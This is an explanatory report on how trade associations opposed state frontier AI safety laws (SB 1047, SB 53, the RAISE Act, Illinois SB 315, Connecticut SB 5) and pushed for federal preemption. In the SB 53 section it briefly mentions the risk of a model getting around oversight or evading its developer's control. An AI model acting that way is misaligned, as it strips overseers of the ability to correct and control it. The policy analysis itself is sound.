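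One part of the objection remained, however. The bill required developers to test for what others might do to a model after training, and a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model. The privacy committee cited a leaked and possibly unreliable figure of 13 trillion tokens (pieces of text) for the training of GPT-4, and noted that as few as 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning, or one for every 65 million in the original training, could begin to alter a model's behaviour. The committee itself doubted that an original developer could guarantee the safety of every model fine-tuned below the bill's threshold.

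The August amendments did not clearly settle this. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no duties as a developer, which would have exempted most people who modified a model. Read literally, the final definition of a "derivative" also excluded copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million, which looks like a drafting error. The original developer still had to consider such changes in its own tests.

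The associations were also right that nobody had good standards for judging these risks. Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, two California Democrats in Congress, said Wiener had greatly improved the bill but still opposed it, partly because they considered the standards, benchmarks and evaluations it depended on "significantly underdeveloped" (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). The bill required developers to consider federal guidance and industry best practice, and the state had until 2027 to issue its own guidance. Until then, developers would have had to decide what was reasonable with little help.

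### Would it have ended open-source release?

Once a developer has published an open-source model's weights, it cannot switch off other people's copies. The coalition argued in its March letter that requiring developers to build in a full shutdown capability and holding them liable for what others did with their models would impede open-source release.

Legislators largely fixed the shutdown problem. In June the privacy committee redefined a full shutdown so that developers could build it into the computers that trained or ran a model instead of the model itself, and excluded modified copies outside the developer's control. The final text went further and limited the duty to training and to models and copies "controlled by a developer", so a developer would not have had to switch off a copy on a stranger's computer. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by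 Silicon Valley* (2024) described a duty to turn off the models that companies directly control.

The incident reporting requirement changed in a similar way. The coalition had complained in March that developers would have to monitor everything people did with an open model. The final bill required developers to report incidents only after learning of them, and it covered modified copies only if the developer controlled them.

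Liability was a harder problem. A company that offers a model through its own website can watch for misuse, block users and fix a faulty safeguard. If it publishes the weights, other people can remove the safeguards, and the company cannot recall the model. The same model might therefore be safe enough to offer as a service but pose an unreasonable risk as an open release. Lofgren and Eshoo predicted that the bill would push developers towards closed models.

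A group of think tanks made the strongest version of the argument that the bill would harm open-source AI. Their letter, published by the International Center for Law & Economics, acknowledged that the bill would not ban any existing open-source model, but called it a "gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". The AI Alliance warned that start-ups would have to rely more on proprietary models, and the U.S. Chamber said that small businesses used open models to compete with larger companies.

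These groups were describing an indirect effect on start-ups. Very few would train a model that cost $100 million, but many might want to build on one that a larger company had released. CalChamber made the same point when it told Newsom that the bill's effects would "flow downstream". If Meta, for example, stopped publishing its largest models to avoid liability, companies the bill did not cover could still lose access to them.

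Supporters responded with the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning and a seat for the open-source community on the oversight board. Neither provision helps a developer that wants to publish a dangerous model, and supporters did not intend them to. Lofgren and Eshoo replied that such a developer could publish from another state, and Californians could still download the model. By September the disagreement was less about the bill's wording than about whether anyone should release a model that could help kill large numbers of people, and how certain the danger must be to justify legal restrictions.

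### Should the law regulate models or their uses?

NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and their co-signers accepted that Wiener had amended the bill in good faith. They still wanted a veto because the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". No amendment could have met this objection without turning SB 1047 into a different bill, since its duties depended on how much computing power went into a model, not on how people used it.

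The associations proposed two alternatives. NetChoice and its co-signers wanted laws that punish people who misuse AI. The CalChamber coalition wanted rules for high-risk applications. Such a rule might cover a model when it helps run a power grid but not when it writes advertisements.

Punishing misuse works best when the offender is alive and within reach of the courts, and when the harm is small enough for punishment afterwards to be an acceptable remedy, so it is a poor answer to a biological attack. Lofgren and Eshoo suggested controlling the physical tools needed to make weapons, which would help prevent biological attacks but not cyberattacks. Neither approach does much about a model whose weights a foreign government steals, or one that acts without any user's instruction, and SB 1047 counted both as safety incidents. Only the developer can test a model and guard its weights before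 anyone else has it.

NetChoice and its co-signers also called the harms "entirely theoretical", because nobody had yet used a foundation model to cause mass casualties. That was true, but the bill was meant to prevent the first such case. The privacy committee quoted the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which argued that rules written after the first concrete harms would almost certainly come too late. NetChoice's letter also cited research that language models cannot learn independently or acquire new skills. Even if that were right, it would have little bearing on whether a person could use a model to help make a weapon.

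The CalChamber coalition also objected to using computing power to determine which models the bill covered. It called the definition "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow", because a small model could be dangerous and a large one harmless. The privacy committee accepted much of this argument. It thought that models trained with 10^25 operations might one day be capable of critical harm, and that models trained with 10^26 might be harmless. Its solution was to let regulators adjust the threshold from 2027.

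The $100 million minimum limited how much this could help. The think tanks pointed out that computing gets cheaper, so a competitor could train an equally capable model a few months later for less than $100 million and have no duties. NetChoice, by contrast, objected to giving regulators any flexibility. It also argued that nobody could work out the "average market price" of computing power, on which the threshold depended. The bill only required the developer to make a reasonable estimate of that price.

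### Should California have waited for Washington?

The CalChamber coalition, NVCA, SIIA and CTA all pointed to existing federal work on AI safety. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers of the riskiest models to notify the government during training and share the results of their safety tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had also set up an AI Safety Institute to develop standards. The U.S. Chamber called SB 1047 "premature" and said it would duplicate this work.

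*AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reported Wiener's reply that he would welcome a strong federal law that overrode his own, but expected an "uphill fight". The final bill would not have applied where federal law preempted it, and it required the state's audit rules and safety guidance to be consistent with guidance from NIST and the AI Safety Institute. These provisions reduced the risk of conflicting standards, but developers would still have had to answer to both California and the federal government.

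The federal work that the associations cited was also less secure than a law. NIST's guidance was voluntary, and a new president can cancel an executive order, as Donald Trump did with Biden's in January 2025. CalChamber had urged Newsom not to let the "unknown outcomes of upcoming elections" hurry him, since California could act the following year. It offered to support a state executive order or bill based on the new federal standards. That offer fits poorly with its argument that global issues call for federal solutions, and suggests that CalChamber objected more to the contents of SB 1047 than to its being a state bill.

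### Would companies have left?

The March coalition letter warned that the bill would encourage developers to move to other states. NVCA made the most detailed economic case. It wrote that more than 4,200 Californian AI start-ups had raised $159 billion since 2020, and that the state relied so heavily on capital gains taxes that even a slight migration could hurt its budget.

These figures show how much California could lose, but not how likely that loss was. NVCA did not name any company that planned to leave or estimate how many would. Its total also covered all AI start-ups, hardly any of which could have afforded to train a covered model.

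Companies able to leave California might not have escaped the bill by moving, because it defined a developer by the model it trained and didn't mention where the company was based. A developer that moved to Texas but kept selling to Californians would probably still have faced a lawsuit from California's attorney general. Wiener dismissed the idea that companies would leave when he answered OpenAI's objections in August, according to Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*.

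He also argued that the bill put into law commitments that the largest companies had already made. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, repeats the point. If that is right, much of the compliance work was already under way. But a company faces no penalty for breaking a voluntary commitment and can drop it when it becomes inconvenient.

CalChamber predicted that the bill's checks on computing customers would drive business away from American cloud providers. The final bill kept these checks, which required operators to collect payment details and internet addresses. But they applied only to customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, so most cloud customers would never have faced them. CalChamber also told Newsom that operators had to predict whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model, but legislators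 had changed "deploy" to "train" in June.

Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody can say how many companies would have left California. The associations' broader claim that such rules would help foreign rivals depends on evidence from outside the state.

### How Newsom's reasons compared

Newsom (2024) agreed with the associations about the size threshold. In his veto message, he wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The CalChamber coalition had made the same criticism in March and repeated it in September.

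His view on regulating uses was also close to theirs. He wrote that the bill did not consider whether someone deployed a system in a high-risk setting or used it for critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Like Lofgren and Eshoo, he wanted rules with a firmer basis in evidence.

But Newsom rejected two of the associations' main arguments. He disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve", which is close to what NetChoice and its co-signers had said about theoretical harms. He also wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He wanted developers to adopt safety protocols, and he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe.

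The governor's veto message does not mention open-source models, shutdown requirements, checks on computing customers or companies leaving the state. He expressed a general concern about innovation but did not adopt the argument that developers should escape responsibility for what others do with their models. His reasons therefore partly overlap with those in the letters, but the overlap does not show whether the letters persuaded him.

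Meeting Newsom's objections would also have meant both broadening the bill to cover small models and narrowing it to exempt low-risk uses. Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. The associations had cited the danger of small models in arguing against SB 1047, but they had not asked for a law covering those models.

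Newsom announced that Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other experts would help the state develop "workable guardrails". A year later the legislature passed SB 53, which Senator Scott Wiener's office said put the group's recommendations into law. Like SB 1047, it required the largest developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents, and it protected their whistleblowers.

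## How did they respond to the state laws that followed?

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, state legislators largely stopped trying to make developers prevent catastrophes and instead required them to disclose how they manage the risk. California enacted such a law in September 2025, New York in December, and Illinois in July 2026. The associations' objections became more technical as the bills became weaker, but none of the technology associations that took a position on California's bill supported it.

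### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers two groups of companies. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), sets out what each group must do.

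All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents and publish a short transparency report with each new model, covering basics such as its intended uses. Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must address ten subjects, including how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it handles the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight.

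The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
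- evading the control of its developer or user.

Developers have 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of a dangerous model, but SB 53 doesn't, and it sets no standard for a good framework. A developer must explain "whether and how" it manages catastrophic risks, and then do what it said it would. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague, because specific commitments are easier to violate.

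The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million and much lower than under SB 1047. But SB 53 is stricter in one respect, because the state can fine a company that fails to publish a framework or report an incident even if nobody is hurt.

Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026).

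### What legislators cut from SB 53

SB 53 was considerably tougher in July 2025 than it later became. That month, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments requiring annual third-party audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The committee also wanted developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model in an emergency, but it would not have required them to keep that ability.

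By September, legislators had removed the audits, and the framework's ten subjects no longer included shutdown. Legislators had also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The attorney general lost the power to redefine which developers the law covered, and a state department will instead make recommendations to the legislature. The committee wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", but did not say which opponent had asked for which change.

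Some of the less prominent cuts matter for safety. The July version of the bill required developers to report any theft of a model's weights. The final text covers theft only if it results in death or injury, so a developer may not have to tell California if a foreign government steals its weights. Legislators also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so outside experts hired to test companies' models aren't covered.

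However, the final law lowered the casualty threshold to 50 people killed or seriously injured, from more than 100 in the July bill.

### What the associations still wanted

The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet had asked Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047. On SB 53 they moved to "oppose unless amended", and their joint letter thanked Senator Wiener for his recent changes. A year earlier, the Chamber and its co-signers had accused him of "demanding unrealistic guarantees" and of writing "industry-killing" rules for cloud providers.

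Other associations did not soften their positions. The committee's list of opponents includes Chamber of Progress, CTA and a "Business Software Association", presumably BSA, which had taken the milder position on SB 1047. The committee warned, however, that some groups might not have had time to reconsider after the latest amendments. The Consumer Technology Association (2025) had written to Newsom in August, asking him to veto SB 53 and four other AI bills unless legislators changed them. It claimed that together the bills put California's and the nation's "global AI leadership in jeopardy".

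CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet were more specific in their joint letter. They first objected that the bill focused on the size of the developer instead of the risk of the model, which they said was consistent with their position on SB 1047. This objection had good support. Newsom's expert working group, whose report SB 53 was meant to implement, had cautioned against thresholds based on the developer, because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models.

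But the letter was wrong to say that SB 53 covered frontier models only if their developers had at least $500 million in revenue. Smaller frontier developers still had to report incidents and publish basic information. Removing the revenue test also wouldn't have extended the law to a small company whose model took less than 10^26 operations to train. The associations' new request for a "risk-based framework for all frontier models" did go further than their 2024 letters. It's hard to tell how much they wanted this, because the higher revenue threshold was one of the changes legislators had just made to satisfy opponents.

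The second complaint also came from the fight over SB 1047. The associations wanted the bill to state that a developer's duties do not cover models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified. This exemption mattered much less under SB 53, which does not make a developer responsible for preventing harm. It could still affect incident reporting, because an incident might involve a modified copy of an open model.

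The rest of the letter dealt with the costs of disclosure:

| Objection in the joint letter | What the bill provided |
|---|---|
| Developers must send summaries of internal risk assessments every three months | A developer could propose another reasonable schedule |
| Criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain those summaries | The summaries were confidential and exempt from public records requests |
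| Developers must justify their redactions | They had to describe the reason only as far as secrecy allowed |
| All the facts may not be known within 15 days | Developers could amend a report later |
| A paperwork error could cost $1 million | That was the maximum, and the amount depended on severity |
| Companies need 60 days to correct a violation before a penalty | No such period |

The bill had already addressed most of these objections, at least in part. The concern about leaks was reasonable, since a legal exemption from disclosure does not stop hackers. But the associations' alternative on redactions would have been worse for the public. They wanted companies to have no duty to disclose confidential material, so readers might never learn that a company had left something out.

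The associations also argued that SB 53 "unnecessarily re-writes" whistleblower law for one industry, since California already protected employees who report illegal acts. The working group had explained that this protection might be inadequate, because releasing a model without following the company's own safety policy can be dangerous without being illegal, and an employee who reports it may then have no protection.

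The working group's report therefore supported the associations' position on revenue thresholds but not on whistleblowers. Its emphasis on independent evaluation also fits poorly with the removal of audits. The associations asked Wiener to align the bill with the report but quoted only the parts favorable to them.

The objections had changed with the bill. SB 53 gave the associations no reason to object to impossible guarantees or shutdown switches, and little reason to warn that companies would leave California, so none of these points appear in the passages that the committee reprinted. The remaining objections were mostly about paperwork, secrecy and penalties. The enacted law kept the revenue threshold, the whistleblower section and the 15-day deadline, and it gave companies no period for correcting violations. The associations and their allies had gained far more from the earlier amendments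 than from this letter.

### New York and Illinois

In June 2025, New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, a bill closer to SB 1047. As passed, it barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required them to report incidents within 72 hours, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Hochul signed the bill in December despite the industry's calls for a veto, after agreeing with legislators to rewrite much of it to resemble California's law. The 2026 amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, applied the main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, but kept New York's 72-hour deadline.

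Illinois then passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as modelled largely on the other two laws. Most of its duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), who must disclose their safety practices and report incidents within 72 hours (*Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*). Illinois also became the first state to require an annual independent audit of a developer's compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

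| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Required from 2028 |
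| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Third-party audit | Yearly, from 2026 | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Start date | None | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with major duties from 2028 |

The Illinois audits will start two years earlier than the ones California's legislators dropped would have. The Illinois House passed the bill 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to MeriTalk, so any lobbying against it persuaded very few legislators. A frontier developer that sells its models nationwide will now need an audit even though California dropped its requirement. A concession in one state does little for the associations if another state adopts the same requirement ten months later, which is one reason they want Congress to override state laws.

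The three laws also help test the patchwork argument, the claim that differing state laws cost more than one national rule. Lawyers who advise companies on the laws disagree about whether they form a patchwork. Levi and colleagues see an "emerging patchwork", but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws "substantially harmonized" and says that together they have created a de facto national standard. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds their scope and substance very similar except for the audits.

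On frontier safety, the second view is more convincing. A company can meet all three reporting deadlines by reporting every incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours when lives are at immediate risk. It would still have to check three sets of definitions and report to three governments, but that is little extra work for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule in place of its own incident reporting, which would reduce duplication if Congress or a federal agency wrote one.

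Support for this kind of law now extends beyond safety groups. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too quickly for prescriptive rules.

### Connecticut's third attempt

Connecticut took longer to pass an AI law, and the law has much less to do with frontier models. In 2024, the state Senate passed a comprehensive AI bill, but Governor Ned Lamont threatened to veto it because he opposed regulating AI state by state (Lazzaro, 2024, *Connecticut swings big on AI regulation—and strikes out*). The next year, supporters removed the most disputed parts of a new bill, and the Senate passed it 32–4 (Craven, 2025, *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them*). CT Mirror reported that this bill also failed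 after Lamont threatened a veto, worried that heavy regulation would hurt the state's businesses.

The 2026 bill, SB 5, combined rules for companion chatbots, automated hiring decisions and AI-generated content with training programmes. Legislators later added restrictions on children's social media feeds. The bill's only major provision on frontier models protects employees who report catastrophic risks. The *Joint Favorable Report* (2026) from the Connecticut General Assembly's General Law Committee explains that the section was meant to let employees report dangerous activities without fear of retaliation. SB 5 does not require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks or undergo audits.

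CCIA (2026) testified against SB 5 on 4 March, arguing that terms such as "frontier developer" were so imprecise that they could cover customer-service chatbots and workplace software. CCIA was commenting on an earlier draft. Its criticism fits the final text poorly, because that version used a threshold of 10^26 operations, far more than anyone needs to build a customer-service chatbot. The Connecticut AI Alliance, a group of universities and other organisations that supported the bill, also wanted a clearer definition so that the bill would not accidentally cover academic researchers and small start-ups.

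CCIA also objected that the phrase "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", which determined when employees had protection, was "inherently subjective". Six months earlier, it had signed the joint letter on SB 53, which criticized almost the same phrase in nearly identical terms, but California enacted that wording anyway.

More broadly, CCIA warned that detailed rules become outdated. It said that if governments had written rules for two-factor authentication, those rules might have blocked passkeys, a newer and safer way to log in. This is a good argument against requiring a particular technique for labelling AI-generated content, but it has little bearing on whether employees should be able to report a danger.

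CCIA also objected to the bill's flexible provisions. SB 5 required labelling only as far as was technically feasible, taking account of costs and the state of the art. CCIA responded that such standards shift over time and would let regulators second-guess companies. Rigid and vague rules both cause problems, but a legislator who tried to fix one problem would have made the other worse. CCIA's most practical suggestion was to improve the bill's safe harbour, which protects companies that follow an approved programme, by adding clear deadlines and protection from later reinterpretation.

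The Consumer Technology Association asked legislators to change Connecticut's AI bill rather than defeat it. In April, it urged them to see how other AI laws performed before adding their own, and to take their definitions from the risk management framework published by NIST, the federal standards agency. In a letter to the House later that month, it again asked legislators to follow emerging national standards (Consumer Technology Association, 2026).

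Connecticut's Senate passed SB 5 by 32–4 and its House by 131–17, margins large enough to override a veto, according to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026). On 6 May, NetChoice asked Governor Lamont to veto the bill, and CCIA did the same the next day.

Most of the letter from NetChoice (2026) was about social media. The bill required platforms to show a health warning that filled 75% of the screen for 30 seconds, and NetChoice called this unconstitutional compelled speech. It devoted one paragraph to frontier models, arguing that the definition of "catastrophic risk" was too vague because someone could misuse almost any powerful technology. The phrases it criticised, "foreseeable and material risk" and "materially contribute", also appear in SB 53, which limits them by specifying kinds of conduct and minimum numbers of casualties or dollars of damage.

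NetChoice also told Lamont that a company operating nationwide would have to comply at once with Connecticut's frontier rules, Colorado's rules on discrimination, Texas's bans on certain uses and California's transparency laws. It claimed that many of these obligations "directly conflict", but gave no example of two that a company could not meet together. Connecticut's 10^26 threshold, which NetChoice cited as part of the problem, is the same as California's. Complying with many laws on different subjects is expensive, particularly for a small company, even when the laws don't conflict.

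NetChoice's letter asked Lamont to veto the bill and reminded him of his own past warnings about a patchwork. But Lamont had developed the bill with Attorney General William Tong and Senator James Maroney, according to the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *AI Bill Signing Ceremony* (2026). National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026) reported that he signed it on 27 May. Most of its provisions took effect on 1 October, and for the most part only the attorney general can enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

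Local business lobbying seems to have achieved more. *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries*, from the Connecticut Business & Industry Association (CBIA), describes changes that capped civil penalties, prevented individuals from suing and left enforcement to the attorney general. CBIA still worried about employment rules written for a single industry, much as CalChamber had in California.

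### Colorado and BSA's support for impact assessments

Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, addresses discrimination rather than loss of control over AI. It requires developers and deployers of AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful bias. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. In May, *AI Regulatory Roundup* (VanDruff, Schneider and Cahill, 2026) reported that enforcement had stopped while legislators worked on an overhaul. By July, AI Law Tracker listed the law's start date as 1 January 2027. More than two years after it passed, the law has not taken full effect, but NetChoice still uses it as an example of the patchwork of state laws.

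BSA has been more willing than most associations to accept new duties on this subject. Its chief executive, Victoria Espinel, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2023 that Congress should require impact assessments from companies that develop or use high-risk AI. In an impact assessment, a company records what a system is for, whom it could harm and what the company has done about it. BSA's 2021 framework on bias had already recommended these assessments.

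This position differs from outright opposition because it would impose a legal duty on BSA's own members. The duty also suits those members, since business customers often want such documentation before they buy software, and a company can assess its own product without letting in an outside auditor. BSA supports rules about particular high-risk uses, so its position does not imply support for laws like SB 53, which apply to a frontier model regardless of its use.

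### The growing number of bills

The associations are responding to far more legislation than they were in 2024. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 634 state AI bills in 2024, of which 99 became law, and 1,208 in 2025, of which 144 became law. The share that passed fell from about 16% to 12%. In *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), Engine, a group that represents start-ups, put the 2026 total at more than 1,500 bills in 45 states.

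On 1 December, Jones (2026) announced CCIA's own survey in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*. CCIA found that nearly every state with a 2026 legislative session had introduced AI legislation, which is consistent with Engine's figure because four states had no regular session that year. Jones names California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York among the most active states on AI safety rules, and mentions the Illinois audits.

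These totals overstate the problem for frontier developers, because only a small fraction of the 1,500 bills would have required anyone to test, audit or control a frontier model. Engine reports that legislators shifted in 2026 from broad AI frameworks to narrower rules on subjects such as chatbots and children.

CCIA's message has also changed little. When CCIA (2025) released the previous year's survey, it warned of an "emerging patchwork". In December 2026, its state policy director, Megan Stokes, again called for a national approach and for safeguards that hold "appropriate actors accountable for harmful conduct". The latter resembles the argument made against SB 1047 that the law should punish misuse.

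The associations have so far fought the frontier laws mainly through lobbying, and CCIA's December announcement does not mention a lawsuit against any of those laws. NetChoice warned Lamont that SB 5 carried a "litigation risk" and pointed to permanent injunctions it had won in Arkansas, Louisiana and Ohio, but those cases concerned age checks for online services, not AI safety.

A challenge to a frontier AI law could use NetChoice's argument about compelled speech. The Supreme Court is generally suspicious of laws that dictate what a speaker must say, but is more lenient when a business must disclose undisputed facts. A requirement that a company describe its own safety tests looks easier to defend than the health warning in SB 5, which made platforms display the state's words. A company might have a better case against a law that forced it to give an opinion on how likely its model was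 to cause a catastrophe.

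## Why do they want Congress to override state AI laws?

Trade associations have weakened many state AI bills, but they cannot stop a legislature from passing a tougher one the following year. A federal law that overrode state AI laws would remove that risk in every state at once. The associations have campaigned for one since the spring of 2025, mainly by arguing that companies cannot work under fifty different sets of rules. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed one.

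### The patchwork argument

Developers train a frontier model once and sell access to it in every state, so they cannot easily offer one version in Illinois and another in Indiana. For this reason, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon."

Each state law also has its own definitions, forms and deadlines. Even if two laws require nearly the same thing, a company has to pay lawyers to read both and staff to file with both states. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a coalition letter that three technology associations signed, adds that companies pass these costs on to consumers.

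Large states can in effect set rules for small ones. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and its co-signers told the Senate that even states without AI laws would get fewer products, because companies would design a single national product to comply with the laws of the states that had them. One co-signer was the Wyoming Chamber of Commerce, whose state could be affected by laws passed in California, where Wyoming residents can't vote.

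Finally, the associations argue that state AI laws hurt small companies most, because they cannot afford a compliance department. The Consumer Technology Association (2025) told senators that more than 80% of its members are small businesses, and NVCA (2025) wrote that contradictory state laws pose "existential risks" to young companies. The U.S. Chamber cited its own finding that 25% of small business owners avoided AI tools because of legal or compliance concerns. But that finding dates from September 2024, before any state had a frontier safety law.

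The third point partly undermines the second. A company that builds one product to satisfy the strictest state follows one set of rules and duplicates only paperwork. Its real complaint is then that the strictest state requires too much, or that people elsewhere never voted for that state's rules. That may be a fair complaint, but a federal rule would resolve it only if the rule were light.

The argument about small companies hardly applies to the frontier safety laws, whose main duties fall only on the largest developers. It is stronger against laws like Colorado's original AI Act, which also covered deployers.

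### How large is the patchwork?

The U.S. Chamber, NVCA and the Consumer Technology Association all cited the more than 1,000 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025. Few of those bills became law. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that most enacted state AI laws put no mandates on developers or deployers, such as those that create study committees or set school guidelines.

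The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, examined the claim about large states in September 2025 and found that no single state was about to set national policy across the whole AI industry. Colorado had passed a sweeping law, but other states had declined to copy it. On frontier safety, however, New York and Illinois have since followed California, with laws similar enough to keep the patchwork small.

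Companies already manage differing state laws on privacy, consumer protection and discrimination, and the associations say they would leave many of these in place. TechNet listed all three among the laws states could still enforce under well-drafted preemption. The Consumer Technology Association said states could even regulate "safety risks", as long as they did not single out AI. Federal preemption would therefore remove only some of the differences between state laws.

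The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *2026 Chamber Technology Priorities* (2026) claims that sweeping state laws "could cost the economy over $50 billion in GDP" and a quarter of a million jobs. It does not explain how these figures were calculated. Fifty billion dollars is less than 0.2% of the roughly $30 trillion U.S. economy.

The Consumer Technology Association pointed to the 1990s, when Congress overrode state rules for the internet, and gave the Internet Tax Freedom Act as an example. That law restricted certain taxes, initially for three years, and did not stop states from regulating safety. The Institute for Law & AI argues, based on the history of earlier technologies, that Congress has always divided authority with the states gradually, overriding fairly narrow categories of state law after seeing how those laws work.

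The associations have a stronger argument about the development of models. The Carnegie Endowment considers model development the strongest case for federal regulation, because the industry is national and the federal government is building expertise that states lack. It names national security risks as an obvious place for Congress to start. This reasoning supports passing a federal safety law, but it gives little support to blocking the state laws before one exists.

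The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, suspects that the largest technology companies want a more permissive legal environment as well as clarity. The U.S. Chamber's priorities support that suspicion, because an association that cared only about uniformity would accept a strict national rule as readily as a lenient one. The Chamber instead wants Congress to stop states from passing sweeping AI laws, resist "one-size-fits-all regulations," and rely on existing laws and voluntary standards.

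### The ten-year moratorium

In 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee made the first major attempt at preemption by adding a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to the Republican budget bill. The ban came with no national rule to replace those laws. Public Citizen counted at least 200 laws that it would have blocked, on subjects from deepfakes to self-driving cars, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

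A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but the Senate's Byrd Rule requires its provisions to relate directly to the budget. Ted Cruz therefore tied the Senate version to federal money. *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, published by his Republican majority on the Senate Commerce Committee, describes an optional $500 million AI programme that would not affect a participating state's technology-neutral laws. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said the wording also put $42 billion in broadband grants at risk, according to the committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

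Most of the large associations supported the moratorium. CCIA (2025) was "encouraged" by it, and NetChoice, NVCA and the Consumer Technology Association wrote to the Senate to support it. More than 100 state and local business groups signed the U.S. Chamber's letter. The letter's six national signatories included the Meat Institute and the Independent Petroleum Association of America, but no technology association.

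ITI was more careful in the passage that Cruz's committee published, endorsing the $500 million for infrastructure and "a predictable national framework" without mentioning a pause on state laws. The National Retail Federation acknowledged that there was "much to learn from the states already regulating AI", but it wanted to pause both existing and future laws, and a ten-year pause would have made that learning difficult.

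TechNet argued that the public wanted the moratorium, citing its own poll in which 76% of voters supported a single national standard for AI development. But the budget bill did not include such a standard. Forty state attorneys general objected that the moratorium would wipe out state rules without replacing them (Morrison Foerster, 2025). NVCA supported the bill even though it wanted the moratorium "paired with thoughtful, adaptive federal standards", which the bill lacked.

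Seventeen Republican governors also opposed the ban. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee worried about children's safety and privacy, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws. TechNet applauded the agreement. It collapsed during the Senate's overnight voting session, according to Inside Privacy, and Blackburn joined Cantwell in moving to strike the whole provision.

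On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed freeze on state AI laws. Bloomberg Law's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) described the freeze as the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz, who had supported the freeze, voted to remove it once the deal had failed. Even so, the trade associations, those companies and the White House's technology advisers together could not hold a simple majority for it.

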